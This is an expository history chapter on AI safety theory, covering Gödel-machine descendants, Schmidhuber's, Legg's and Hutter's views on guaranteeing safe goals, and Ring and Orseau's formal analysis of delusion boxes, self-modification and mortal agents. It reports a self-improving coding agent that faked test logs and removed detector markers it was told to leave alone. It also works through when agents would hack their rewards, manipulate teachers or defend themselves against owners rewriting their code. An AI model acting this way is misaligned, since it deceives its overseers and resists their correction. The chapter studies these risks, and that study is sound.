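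The systems named after the Gödel machine in 2025 returned to measuring whether changes helped. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. They dropped the proof requirement because proving that most changes are beneficial is impossible in practice. Their system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it propose a change to itself, and tests the result on programming problems. Over many rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The language model and the rules for choosing which agents to modify stayed fixed, so this system rewrites much less of itself than Schmidhuber's could.

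Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to testing, because a benchmark score does not depend on whether the agent can prove that its own reasoning is sound. But a test measures only the current agent, while Schmidhuber's target theorem also took account of what the agent's successors would do. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried to recover some of this in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025. They found that the agents with the best scores do not always have the best descendants, so they judged each agent by how well its descendants do. This is an estimate from past results, so it cannot rule out a descendant that performs well for a while and then goes wrong, like the letter sorter that learns to print postcodes.

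Agents can also cheat on tests. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent sometimes pretended to have used its tools. In one case it faked a log of tests it had never run, and later took the log as evidence that its code worked. They then asked the system to reduce these fabrications and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although they had told it not to touch them.

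Eurisko's self-crediting rule had done much the same thing more than forty years earlier. Requiring a proof would not have helped if the goal was the detector's score, because removing the markers did raise that score, and a Gödel machine with that goal could have found a very short proof of this. The researchers caught the trick by reading the record the system keeps of every change it makes.

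## Whether a safe goal can be guaranteed: Schmidhuber, Legg and Hutter, 2006–2012

A Gödel machine keeps the goal its first user gives it, so its safety depends on that user. Critics wanted the designers to say which goals would be safe and how to ensure that every powerful machine had one. Schmidhuber, Legg and Hutter all set this problem aside at some point, for different reasons. A designer may think that nobody can guarantee a safe goal, that it is too early to try, or that choosing goals is a job for philosophers or politicians. If a guarantee is impossible, there is no point looking for one. If it is only too early, the designer should be able to say when the work ought to begin. If the job belongs to somebody else, that person needs to know about it before the machine exists.

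### Schmidhuber's answer to Kruel

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing AI researchers to find out what academics thought about the risks of advanced AI. He told them that he was not a journalist and was conducting informal interviews for LessWrong, where he wrote as XiXiDu (Gyrodiot, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, 2020). He posted Schmidhuber's answers on 15 June in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011).

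Kruel asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out. Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months." He thought it very likely that, within the next few decades, an AI at or below human level could make itself vastly superhuman in hours or days, mostly because some of his group's work seemed close to achieving this.

Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build a general AI. Schmidhuber answered with a passage from one of his papers, according to which all attempts to make sure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He did not name the paper. From its subject and date, it was most probably *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), his reply to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers about the technological singularity. The passage contains an argument with four premises:

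1. Somebody will publish a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, in the form of code that accepts any utility function.
2. Many users will give such AIs many different goals, which will often conflict at least partly with human goals.
3. The AIs will compete, and the laws of physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help their AIs most to multiply and become dominant.
4. The survivors will define in hindsight which values are good, because only survivors promote their values.

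The first two premises are enough to show that not every AI will be provably friendly. But a single unfriendly program would make that conclusion true, so it gives nobody a reason to stop trying to build a friendly AI. To argue that people should stop trying, Schmidhuber also needs the third premise, and friendly AIs would have to lose the competition.

### Would there be a competition?

A LessWrong reader, loup-vaillant, thought that Schmidhuber had contradicted himself, because if an AI can become vastly superhuman in days, the first one to do so might take over the world before it has any rivals. David Krueger replied some years later that this depends on how fast the change is. He added that the world is big, and that an AI without physical means might get stuck on many practical problems.

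If every AI doubles its resources in the same time, the effect of a 30-day lead depends on how long doubling takes. If it takes one day, the first AI will be 2^30 (about a billion) times as big as the second when the second starts, and it will keep that advantage. If it takes a year, the first AI will be only about 6% bigger. Schmidhuber can therefore expect both an explosion and a competition only if an AI's intelligence grows much faster than its resources. This is possible, because an AI that becomes brilliant over a weekend may still need years to build factories. But he didn't argue for it, and a brilliant AI might find a way to stop its rivals without factories.

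If AIs compete, friendliness could well be a handicap. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends part of its income on human welfare and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the friendly AI will hold 29% of their combined resources after a century and about 1% after 500 years.

The friendly AI could avoid most of this loss by waiting. If it cares about people who will live in the distant future, it can reinvest as much as its rival now and be generous later. Patient AIs have the advantage in this kind of competition, whether their goals are kind or cruel. But some spending can't wait, because people need food, land and protection in the meantime. This would be a serious burden for a small AI but trivial for one that already controls much more than people need.

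Selection also requires variety in goals. In biology, mutation keeps producing variants, but Gödel machines preserve their utility functions when they rewrite themselves. If the competitors work like Schmidhuber's design, all the variety must come from the goals users originally chose. With enough users, somebody will probably choose a goal that leads to ruthless expansion, so Schmidhuber's second premise matters more than it first appears.

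### Keeping the recipe secret

Another LessWrong user, jimrandomh, agreed with Schmidhuber but was "shocked" that he had not taken the next step of concluding that anyone who finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. He had the impression that academics find refusing to publish unthinkable, and he thought this could be very dangerous. Kruel offered to put a follow-up question to Schmidhuber. Shulman advised Kruel to consider the downsides, since criticism from laymen might give prominent researchers a bad impression of the whole subject.

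Secrecy would delay the events in Schmidhuber's argument, but other people could find the same recipe. If 20 groups find it and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The delay is valuable only if somebody uses it, perhaps to build a safe machine first or to agree on rules about who may run the code. Still, jimrandomh had found a real gap, because Schmidhuber treated publication as inevitable even though he was one of the people most likely to have to decide whether to publish.

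### What the survivors call good

Schmidhuber's last premise is plausible if it only predicts how the survivors will use the word "good", since winners usually think well of themselves. But Kruel had asked about making AI friendly to "us and our values", and a prediction of what future machines will call good doesn't answer his question. If a tyrant killed all his opponents and raised the next generation to admire him, everyone alive would say he was right. That wouldn't make him right, and his opponents would still have had good reason to resist him.

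Philosophers have long objected to deriving values from facts. *Evolutionary Values*, a web page that tries to base values on evolution, acknowledges that critics call this the "naturalistic fallacy". Schmidhuber could avoid the charge by saying that values are good only in the sense that somebody approves of them. His quotation marks around "good" suggest that he had something like this in mind. Even then, people who approve of kindness today have a reason to try to ensure that kind machines survive.

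The Gödel machine works on the same principle, since it would never adopt a new goal merely because machines with that goal will win. Schmidhuber designed it to keep its present values, but his answer to Kruel did not allow people to keep theirs.

### Legg's theorem about prediction

Schmidhuber thought a safe goal could not be guaranteed because too many people would be building AIs. Five years earlier, Legg had looked for a mathematical reason that would apply even with only one builder. He started from a theorem on the limits of prediction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), which he later included in his thesis.

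The theorem is about programs that see the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next bit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Let us say that a predictor has power n if it learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits. The argument then goes as follows:

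1. For any predictor, one can construct a sequence that it never learns, by making each bit the opposite of its guess. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor itself and a few more instructions, say c bits of them.
2. A predictor of power n must therefore have a complexity greater than n − c. Otherwise, the sequence that defeats it would be among those that it is supposed to learn.
3. Now take a system of axioms that proves only true statements, and write a program that goes through all its proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor has power n. The program then prints that predictor. It needs a fixed number of bits, d, for the axioms and the search, and about 2·log₂ n bits to specify n.
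4. The predictor it prints has a complexity of at most d + 2·log₂ n bits, since this short program produces it. For large n, that is less than n − c, which contradicts step 2. So the program never finds such a proof, because none exists.

Suppose c is 1,000 and d is 10,000. A predictor of power 20,000 needs more than 19,000 bits, but if anyone could prove that it had this power, a program of about 10,030 bits could find it. So nobody can prove from these axioms that a predictor has this power.

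Powerful predictors exist. Only finitely many sequences have a complexity of at most n bits, so some predictor contains a program for each of them and uses the first one that matches the bits so far. But to know that this predictor works, one would have to know which programs produce bits forever and which eventually stop producing them, and no system of axioms can decide this for every program.

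This result is stronger than the usual remarks about Gödel and computers because it covers every sufficiently powerful predictor, however carefully somebody designed it. People often say that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Programmers reasonably answer that they don't write arbitrary programs, but programs they understand and can often prove to work, and that answer fails here.

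The theorem's weak point is its definition of power. A predictor of power n has to learn even those sequences whose short programs might take longer than the age of the universe to produce each bit. No human can do that, and an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still be unable to do it. Legg himself noted in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that many of the theoretical problems disappear under even weak limits on the time needed to compute the sequences. A simple predictor can then run every program for the permitted time and follow the first one that fits. It is easy to prove that this works, though it is hopelessly slow.

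### From prediction to Friendly AI

In September 2006 Legg argued on his blog that nobody can prove an AI to be Friendly. A decade later, Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* recorded that Legg had thought he had a sketch of a proof, "but in the end it wasn't solid". According to a reader of Nintil, the main idea was that proving an AI both powerful and safe requires first proving that it is powerful, which incompleteness makes impossible. The argument has some appeal if a Friendly AI is one that benefits people. A machine too stupid to cure a disease or foresee a flood can't do much good, so a proof that an AI will benefit people has to include a proof of its abilities.

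The same reader answered that one could prove only that the AI is safe *if* it is powerful, without proving that it is powerful. As an example, he gave proofs that certain idealised programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The answer is logically sound, because the theorem does not rule out proving statements that merely mention power. Nintil's author still saw a big gap between simple agents in simple games and a fully general AI.

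How far a conditional proof can go depends on what "safe" means. A machine that prescribes drugs might have a rule never to give one if it estimates the risk of serious harm at more than 1%. A programmer may be able to prove from the code that the machine will always follow this rule, whatever its abilities. To prove that the patients will be safe, the programmer would also have to prove that the machine's estimates are accurate, which means proving how well it predicts. Legg's argument therefore threatens guarantees about what will happen to people much more than guarantees about how a machine makes decisions.

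The second type of guarantee is still worth having. Michael Wilson, who ran research at a small AI company, argued on the AGI list that merely probable safety is hard to maintain through repeated self-modification, because errors that the AI doesn't quickly fix are likely to move its goals away from what people want. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, and errors are independent and permanent, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. At 99.9% per rewrite, the chance is 90%. Wilson preferred provable Friendliness where it was available, but he also wanted many layers of redundancy, "just to be sure".

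Others thought that insisting on a proof could make things worse. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute, compared a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving a "40% promise of safety". The imperfect plan gives a 16% chance of a good outcome (40% of 40%), so it is the better choice if the world gets only one machine. If there are two machines, each with a separate 40% chance of being safe, both will be safe only 16% of the time, even if the plan succeeds. With many machines, something close to a proof seems necessary.

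### Legg's move from "impossible" to "too early"

By 2008 Legg had a more practical objection. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem before building a powerful AI. Legg considered this risky. He wrote that someone who works on Friendliness without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also expected somebody to build the first powerful AI before Friendliness was solved, so anyone who followed the plan would probably not be first. A reader answered that building it faster is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. That would be right if Legg were the only person trying, but if somebody more careless is going to build a powerful AI anyway, even an uncertain plan may be better than arriving second.

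Legg's thesis, which a committee that included Hutter and Schmidhuber accepted in June of that year, ends with a section on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He wrote that the consequences would be profound and that there was at least a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future, so it was "only prudent" to prepare. He argued that if people waited until the machines seemed very likely to appear soon, it would be too late to think the issues through. Societies had argued for centuries about principles that now seem obvious, such as racial equality, and he thought good answers about machines would not come quickly either. He concluded that "we need to be seriously working on these things now."

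Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on the problem, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He added that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was looking into whether the theory of AIXI could help in studying safety. Legg, who no longer treated AIXI only as a theory of intelligence, hoped his own introduction to it would encourage others to look into the same question.

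He was no more optimistic by 31 October 2009, when he gave a talk in London to about 50 people and ended it with a slide about the early 2020s called "the Halloween Scenario". David Wood (2009), who reported on the talk in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought the slide deserved a lot of attention.

Kruel also interviewed Legg in 2011. Legg told him that AI was the risk he worried about most this century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. But he called provable friendliness a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to say how to make one safe. He thought people could usefully address some theoretical issues, but that an abstract analysis would be shaky without a concrete understanding of the machine.

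In 2006 Legg tried to prove that the project could not succeed, and in 2011 he thought that most of it had to wait for a concrete design. His later position is more reasonable, but it creates a problem with timing. He had predicted in 2008 that Friendliness would take longer than turning a design into a machine. If he was right on both points, the machine would come first unless someone persuaded every group with a design to stop.

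Other researchers thought it was too early but didn't share Legg's worry. Schmidhuber told Kruel that some people in AI were interested in the risks but that most didn't think them relevant "right now". Most of the experts Kruel wrote to had not replied. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel paraphrased an anonymous answer from one who took the risks seriously but saw no present threat and expected the issue to become pressing "at some point". The paraphrase gives no date or warning sign to look out for.

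### Hutter's two articles of 2012

Hutter (2012) also responded to Chalmers, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and asked who will set the goals of superintelligent machines. People could try out many goals at first, he wrote, "but ultimately we will lose control", because the AIs will build further AIs. He imagined a virtual world full of programs. Those that seek computing power would gain more of it and spread, while the others would die out, until nearly all the remaining programs were competing for resources. They would limit their hostility only where this was in their interest, much as modern states often prefer trade to war. Hutter expected this world to be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants.

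He was less reassuring about the people outside it. If the programs expand by turning more and more matter into computers, humans will have to compete with them for resources and will probably be forced to flee, but the expansion will soon be too fast to escape.

This is close to Schmidhuber's selection argument, and the same doubts about patient AIs and a dominant first machine apply to it. But Hutter described exceptions in which a powerful world government might suppress the competition, greatly reducing privacy and freedom, or a single mind might inhabit the world from the start. He then limited his discussion to worlds shaped by evolutionary pressure, so his prediction that people will lose control depends partly on that choice.

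He expected competition to breed ever more intelligent agents, until their society came to resemble a society of AIXIs. He therefore thought that studying AIXI could show what superintelligent machines would be like. Both this article and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, from the same month, list questions about AIXI's conduct, and the answers differ in one important place:

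| Question about AIXI | *Can Intelligence Explode?* | *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Will it listen to and trust a teacher? | Likely yes | Yes |
| Will it copy itself? | Likely yes, if it believes that copies serve its goals | The same |
| Will it improve itself? | Likely yes | The same |
| Will it commit suicide? | Likely yes if raised to expect heaven, likely no if raised to expect hell | The same |
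| Will it manipulate or threaten its teachers? | Likely yes | No answer |
| Will it be a psychopath or a killer, or friendly? | No answer | No answer |

Hutter had gone further on manipulation than in 2003, when he wrote only that an intelligent agent may do such things. He still did not say that AIXI would kill its users, although Yudkowsky had reported that he did.

In *One Decade*, Hutter suggested that many of the answers depend on AIXI's upbringing. The question about suicide is a good example, because an agent that expects endless reward after death can't observe anything beforehand that would prove it wrong. He also wrote that AIXI can learn from rather crude teachers as long as the reward leans in the "right" direction. This is true if the teacher's mistakes are random, since they average out, but AIXI will learn to flatter if the teacher consistently rewards flattery more than honest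 answers.

Hutter hoped that mathematics might one day settle whether an agent like AIXI will be benign or will "kill or enslave humans". He treated this as a problem of predicting what a given agent will do, which suits his theory well. On the separate question of what the agent *should* want, he mostly wrote about what people and machines will come to value. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* he predicted that life will lose value once copying a mind costs almost nothing. He wrote that it might then be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs if they are abundant "and/or" have backups. But these two conditions are very different, because an AI with a backup from yesterday loses a day, while an AI without one loses everything, however many others there are. Being easy to replace may explain why a society would stop caring about its members, but it does not justify that indifference.

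Hutter came closest to discussing goals in some personal remarks near the end of the article. He said he had considered which futures were plausible, but not which were desirable. He questioned how much freedom people have to shape the future and whether anyone can beat evolutionary forces. He also thought that what is desirable is necessarily subjective, and he wasn't sure whether "we" should mean all humans or whichever species or government is dominant at the time. He concluded that discussing these questions was "clearly beyond the scope of this article".

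Hutter may fairly leave ethics to others in an article about whether intelligence can explode. But his doubt about evolutionary forces is a reason to think that nobody can choose the outcome, in which case philosophers cannot help. If people can choose, the choice matters a great deal, as his own suggestions for universal values show. They include diversity, Friendly AI, and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it, a condition that a world without humans could satisfy.

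## Formal tests of reward-seeking and self-modifying agents, 2011

Before Hutter wrote his two articles, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had used his formalism to work out what agents like AIXI would do if they could tamper with their own inputs or program. They presented a pair of papers one after the other on 6 August 2011, according to the AGI conference's *Schedule* (2011). The conference gave the pair that year's $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

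One paper is about agents that rewrite their own code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, also covers agents that can falsify what they see. It came closer than any earlier work to expressing, in AIXI's own mathematics, the critics' worry that agents would take control of their rewards.

### The delusion box

AIXI normally receives whatever the environment sends it. Ring and Orseau divided the environment into an inner environment, which is the world itself, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the inner environment has just sent and passes the result to the agent. The initial program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every reward into a 1, or one that shows a tidy room however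 messy the room really is.

The box represents any means by which a machine might feed itself false inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. With a box, the agent can cheat however well its designers chose the reward. This differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward, as when a robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything soon learns to drive in circles.

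Two assumptions make cheating easy. The inner environment cannot read the box's program, so nobody in it can punish the agent for what the program does. The agent has also already explored enough to think the box probably exists.

### Four agents, four utility functions

The paper compares four agents. They all plan as AIXI does and start from a prior over programs, but they differ in what they value and when:

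| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Goal-seeker | 1 at the moment its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeker | Minus the total weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

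The reward-seeker becomes AIXI if its prior gives each n-bit program the weight 2^−n. The knowledge-seeker's utility leads it to try to rule out as many wrong hypotheses as it can by a fixed date.

**The reward-seeker** uses the box. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because it brings the maximum reward of 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better when P is above 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 71% if r̄ is 0.6, and 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

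These thresholds are conservative, because they assume that an agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 steps left, earns 0.6 per step by honest work, and loses only one step's reward if the attempt fails. Trying is then worth 100·P + 59.4·(1 − P), compared with 60 for not trying, so the agent should try if P is above about 1.5%.

A footnote adds that the Gödel machine would not prevent this, which is right if its utility function counts rewards.

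**The goal-seeker** also uses the box, because its goal refers only to its observations. Suppose a robot's goal is to see a parcel on the doormat. Fetching the parcel takes ten steps, but the box can produce the right sequence of images in three. Each step halves the value of success, so using the box is worth at least P·2^−3 and fetching the parcel is worth 2^−10. The robot uses the box if P is above 2^−7, or about 0.8%.

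The result depends largely on the extreme impatience in this agent's definition. If each step reduced the value of success by only 1%, the same calculation would require P to be above 93%, or above about 29% if the robot could still fetch the parcel after a failed attempt. Using the box also has to be faster than fetching the parcel, or this agent gains nothing from it.

**The prediction-seeker** seeks an environment it can predict. Each wrong guess rules out at least half the weight of the remaining environments, so a predictor makes about n errors if the true environment starts with a weight of 2^−n. Suppose n is 1,000, but all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 2^−10. The agent then needs only about ten errors to conclude that there is a box, and it may still make 990 more. It can avoid these by having the box output zeros forever.

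**The knowledge-seeker**, by contrast, has reason to avoid the box. While it sees only what it has written into the box, it learns nothing about the inner environment, and every environment with a box still fits the history. It can rule out more of these environments by observing the inner environment directly.

### Two steps with a box

A small example shows how the reward-seeker and the knowledge-seeker differ. Suppose the world contains a hidden two-bit code. The agent considers four environments, one for each possible code, and gives each a weight of 1/4. All four contain a delusion box. The agent has two steps, and the knowledge-seeker values only what it knows after the second. Looking at the world reveals the next bit of the code and gives a reward of 0.6. Using the box to replace the whole observation gives a reward of 1 but reveals no bit.

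| Plan | Total reward | Weight left after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Look twice | 1.2 | 1/4 |
| Look once and replace one observation | 1.6 | 1/2 |
| Replace both observations | 2.0 | 1 |
| Look twice, but use the box to change the rewards to 1 | 2.0 | 1/4 |

The reward-seeker takes either of the last two plans, since both bring a total reward of 2.0. The knowledge-seeker rejects any plan that hides a bit from it, but it is indifferent between the first plan and the last because the rewards in this example contain no information about the code. It therefore avoids only plans that lose information, and would be willing to use a box that lost none.

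The knowledge-seeking agent may even have a reason to use the delusion box. If it were unsure whether the box existed, it would start with eight possible environments, four with a box and four without. Testing the box once would rule out half of them, as many as observing one bit would. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*.

### Statements and arguments

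Shulman, writing on LessWrong, described the results as the first formal proofs on the subject and called them trivial. The paper presents them more modestly, as "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs, although it includes proofs where possible.

The argument about the reward-seeker comes closest to a proof, because it needs only the inequality above and a high enough P. The argument about the knowledge-seeker is weaker, because it covers an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. That agent's utility still depends on what a learner could rule out, so it chooses the experiments that would convince a learner most quickly. The authors expect that a real learner would behave similarly, but they do not prove it. Yet they write in their discussion that, of the four *learning* agents, only the knowledge-seeker will avoid constant use of the box.

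Hibbard argued in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the delusion box, often treated as another name for wireheading, is exactly analogous to it only for the reward-seeker. The goal-seeker has no reward signal to stimulate, so it fakes evidence that it has reached its goal and then believes that evidence. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also have to replace their view of the world and can no longer observe it, whereas the reward-seeker can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation as it was.

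The delusion box covers only wireheading through an agent's inputs. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) later extended the analysis to other parts of the agent in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They started from AIXI, gave the environment access to more and more of its parts, and listed the ways of wireheading that each change made possible. They also tested such agents in simulations.

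### The Simpleton Gambit

The other paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), is about the agent's own code. Unlike in AIXI's formula, each action also includes the text of the program that will choose the next action, so the agent can rewrite itself completely in a single step. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs this program. The environment can't change the program's text but can read it, so it can reward or punish the agent for its program as well as its behavior.

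The paper uses this power to make the agent an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. The environment promises the agent a higher reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that can only repeat some default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* notes that a utility-maximising agent would accept, but that an agent mistaken about the offer would end up with very little, because it could no longer do anything about the mistake.

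If the reward-seeker has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step, keeping its intelligence gives it a total reward of 60. Accepting a genuine offer of 1 per step gives it 100. If a false offer would leave it with nothing, it should accept when the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

The goal-seeker and the knowledge-seeker will also change their code under pressure from the environment, according to Yampolskiy's summary of the results. This makes sense for the knowledge-seeker if, for example, the environment opens its archives only to simpletons. The original agent would not be there to understand what the archives contain, but its utility depends only on which environments the history rules out. An agent of a fifth kind, the survival agent, always refuses, because its only goal is to keep its original code. (The same summary says that the reward-seeker uses the delusion box to modify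 its code. In fact the box changes its inputs.)

Whether the prediction-seeking agent would become a simpleton in return for a promise of endless zeros depends on how its utility is defined. It would accept if utility counts how often its original predictor would have guessed right, since zeros are easy to predict, but not if the new program has to make the guesses itself, since the simpleton cannot guess.

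The simpleton gambit qualifies what Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about drives. An intelligent agent normally has a reason to keep its abilities, because they help it reach its goal, but it will give them up for a large enough gain. It may also stop holding its goal, since a simpleton doesn't use a utility function. The agent still follows the rule behind goal-content integrity, because it judges the simpleton's future by its current utility function and finds the trade worthwhile.

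Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when that rule holds. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its *current* utility function. An agent that used its future utility function instead would readily adopt one that gives maximum utility for doing nothing. An agent that failed to foresee that a new goal would change its later behaviour might change its goal by accident.

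Hutter co-wrote the paper. Its result supports Schmidhuber's answer about bogus utility functions, since the Gödel machine is meant to satisfy both conditions. But "harmless" here means harmless by the agent's own standard. A reward-seeker that meets both conditions will keep its utility function but may still become a simpleton or use a delusion box, since either can maximise reward.

### Agents that can die

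In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can write the agent's code as well as read it. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may be different. An agent can therefore die, in the sense that its body keeps acting but its program no longer pursues the agent's utility.

Ring and Orseau then claim that a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. They argue this for a simple case in which the agent's program can only be the original or a simpleton program that sets the box to output a reward of 0. The original sets the box to output 1 in every step. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so maximising reward means preserving the code. The argument covers the optimal agent, which knows its environment, but they think it is reasonable to expect a learning agent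 to become like it in the limit.

Hutter had predicted that AIXI's interest in survival would keep it from hacking its reward. In this model, the agent hacks its reward first and then has only survival left to work for.

The prediction-seeker also comes to resemble the survival agent, but it faces what the paper calls a "cruel dilemma", because it has to look at the world to stay alive and risks prediction errors whenever it looks. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe state in which to use the box, or may reach its goal honestly if that is less dangerous. The knowledge-seeker has to stay alive to learn, but survival alone teaches it nothing, so it keeps investigating, a little more timidly than before.

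Pure survival is an unattractive goal even for the agent that has it. If an environment deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it presses button 0, and then restores it, the agent will eventually stop pressing the button for good. It will then not find out if the button later becomes safe, or even necessary.

The link between reward and survival also depends on the value assigned to death. AIXI's prior assigns probabilities that can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing perceptions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They found that merely shifting or stretching the reward scale can radically change AIXI's behaviour.

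If a dead agent receives nothing, and this counts as 0, then no outcome is worse than death when rewards range from 0 to 1. If one subtracts 1 from every reward, honest work that used to bring 0.6 per step now brings -0.4, and the agent does better by dying at once. A delusion box set to the new maximum of 0 is only as good as death, so this agent would have no reason to defend it. This doesn't happen in Ring and Orseau's model, because a dead agent goes on receiving the lowest reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that one can read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as one can read it as death.

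### How much of this refutes Hutter

The first half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* doesn't address Hutter's argument about survival, because the agents in it are immortal. The second half makes them mortal, but using the delusion box adds nothing to the risk p from the earlier calculation about shutdown. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, and a reward-seeker that alters only its reward can still see any danger coming. The agent therefore uses the box.

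The papers therefore refute the idea that AIXI has a built-in reluctance to cheat, like a person's distaste for drugs. Hutter's guess that cheating would be dangerous in practice could still be right, because the papers contain no estimate of the risk for a robot among people.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent already believes in the box. The inequality holds once P is high enough, but an agent that has a dogmatic prior or has stopped exploring may never reach a high enough P.

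The critics mainly feared that an AIXI agent would get rid of people to keep its reward button safe. The papers include the elements of this scenario, and they list "eliminating threats", hiding and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeker to reach a safe state. But they don't model an agent defending its box against people who try to take it away.

To extend the calculation, suppose that a reward-seeker has its box set to 1, has 100 steps left, and faces a 1% risk in each step that its owners will rewrite its code. It can expect a total reward of about 63, or about 95 if it can cut that risk to 0.1%. An honest agent that earns 0.6 per step would also gain from the same reduction, from about 38 to 57, but defending itself would take time from the work that earns its reward. The deluded agent gets its reward whatever it does in the world, so it can use all its actions to defend itself. Whether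 it would succeed, or would find it easier to keep its owners happy, depends on the environment.

### Who had the argument first

Shulman credited Yudkowsky with the informal argument and thought that former students of AIXI's originators had written the formal version. When another LessWrong user asked whether the two discoveries were independent, Shulman was not sure. He guessed that any connection was by word of mouth through Schmidhuber's and Hutter's labs.

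Ring and Orseau were close to those labs. Ring worked at IDSIA, where Hutter had developed AIXI, and Orseau worked at AgroParisTech, a university in Paris. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks edited the conference proceedings (2011), and Hutter, by then in Australia, sat on the organising committee. Ring had finished his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 1994 and was not a former student of Hutter or Schmidhuber.

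The delusion paper has six references: two to Hutter, one each to Schmidhuber and Solomonoff, and two to its authors' own work. It does not credit Yudkowsky or any other safety critic. The two groups almost certainly knew of each other by August 2011, since the conference programme also included posters by Yudkowsky and Dewey and workshop talks by Omohundro and Shulman, but the papers were finished by then.

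Yudkowsky had made the argument earlier. According to LessWrong's wiki, which links to an SL4 message filed under January 2005, he had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Dai had already raised the problem with Hutter in 2002, and Hutter had written about it himself in 2003.

The worry was widely shared by 2011, and the formal work may well have grown out of Hutter's own text. The papers' new contributions seem to be a mathematical definition of the box, a comparison of several agents with different utility functions, and the finding that one of these agents has a reason to keep observing the world. There is no evidence that these contributions came from Yudkowsky.

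### The knowledge-seeker as a design

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended.

The knowledge-seeking agent has a technical weakness, however. The paper assumes that environments are deterministic programs. If the real world contains a fair coin, each toss rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses, so ten tosses cut their weight by a factor of about a thousand. The agent would count this as excellent progress and might watch the coin forever. MaRDI portal's *Laurent Orseau* lists a later paper, from 2013, on knowledge-seeking agents for environments that involve chance.

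A larger difficulty is that the design gives people no way to tell the agent what to do. A reward-seeker at least does useful work until it finds the box. A knowledge-seeker studies whatever will rule out the most hypotheses, and its utility function does not account for harm. For example, it could learn a great deal about a hospital by cutting off the electricity. Ring and Orseau had found an agent with a good reason not to deceive itself, but most people would not want a powerful machine to have its goal. In a follow-up, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring left the choice of goal aside and made the environment compute the agent as well.

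## Replacing the reward with a utility function: Hibbard, Dewey and later work

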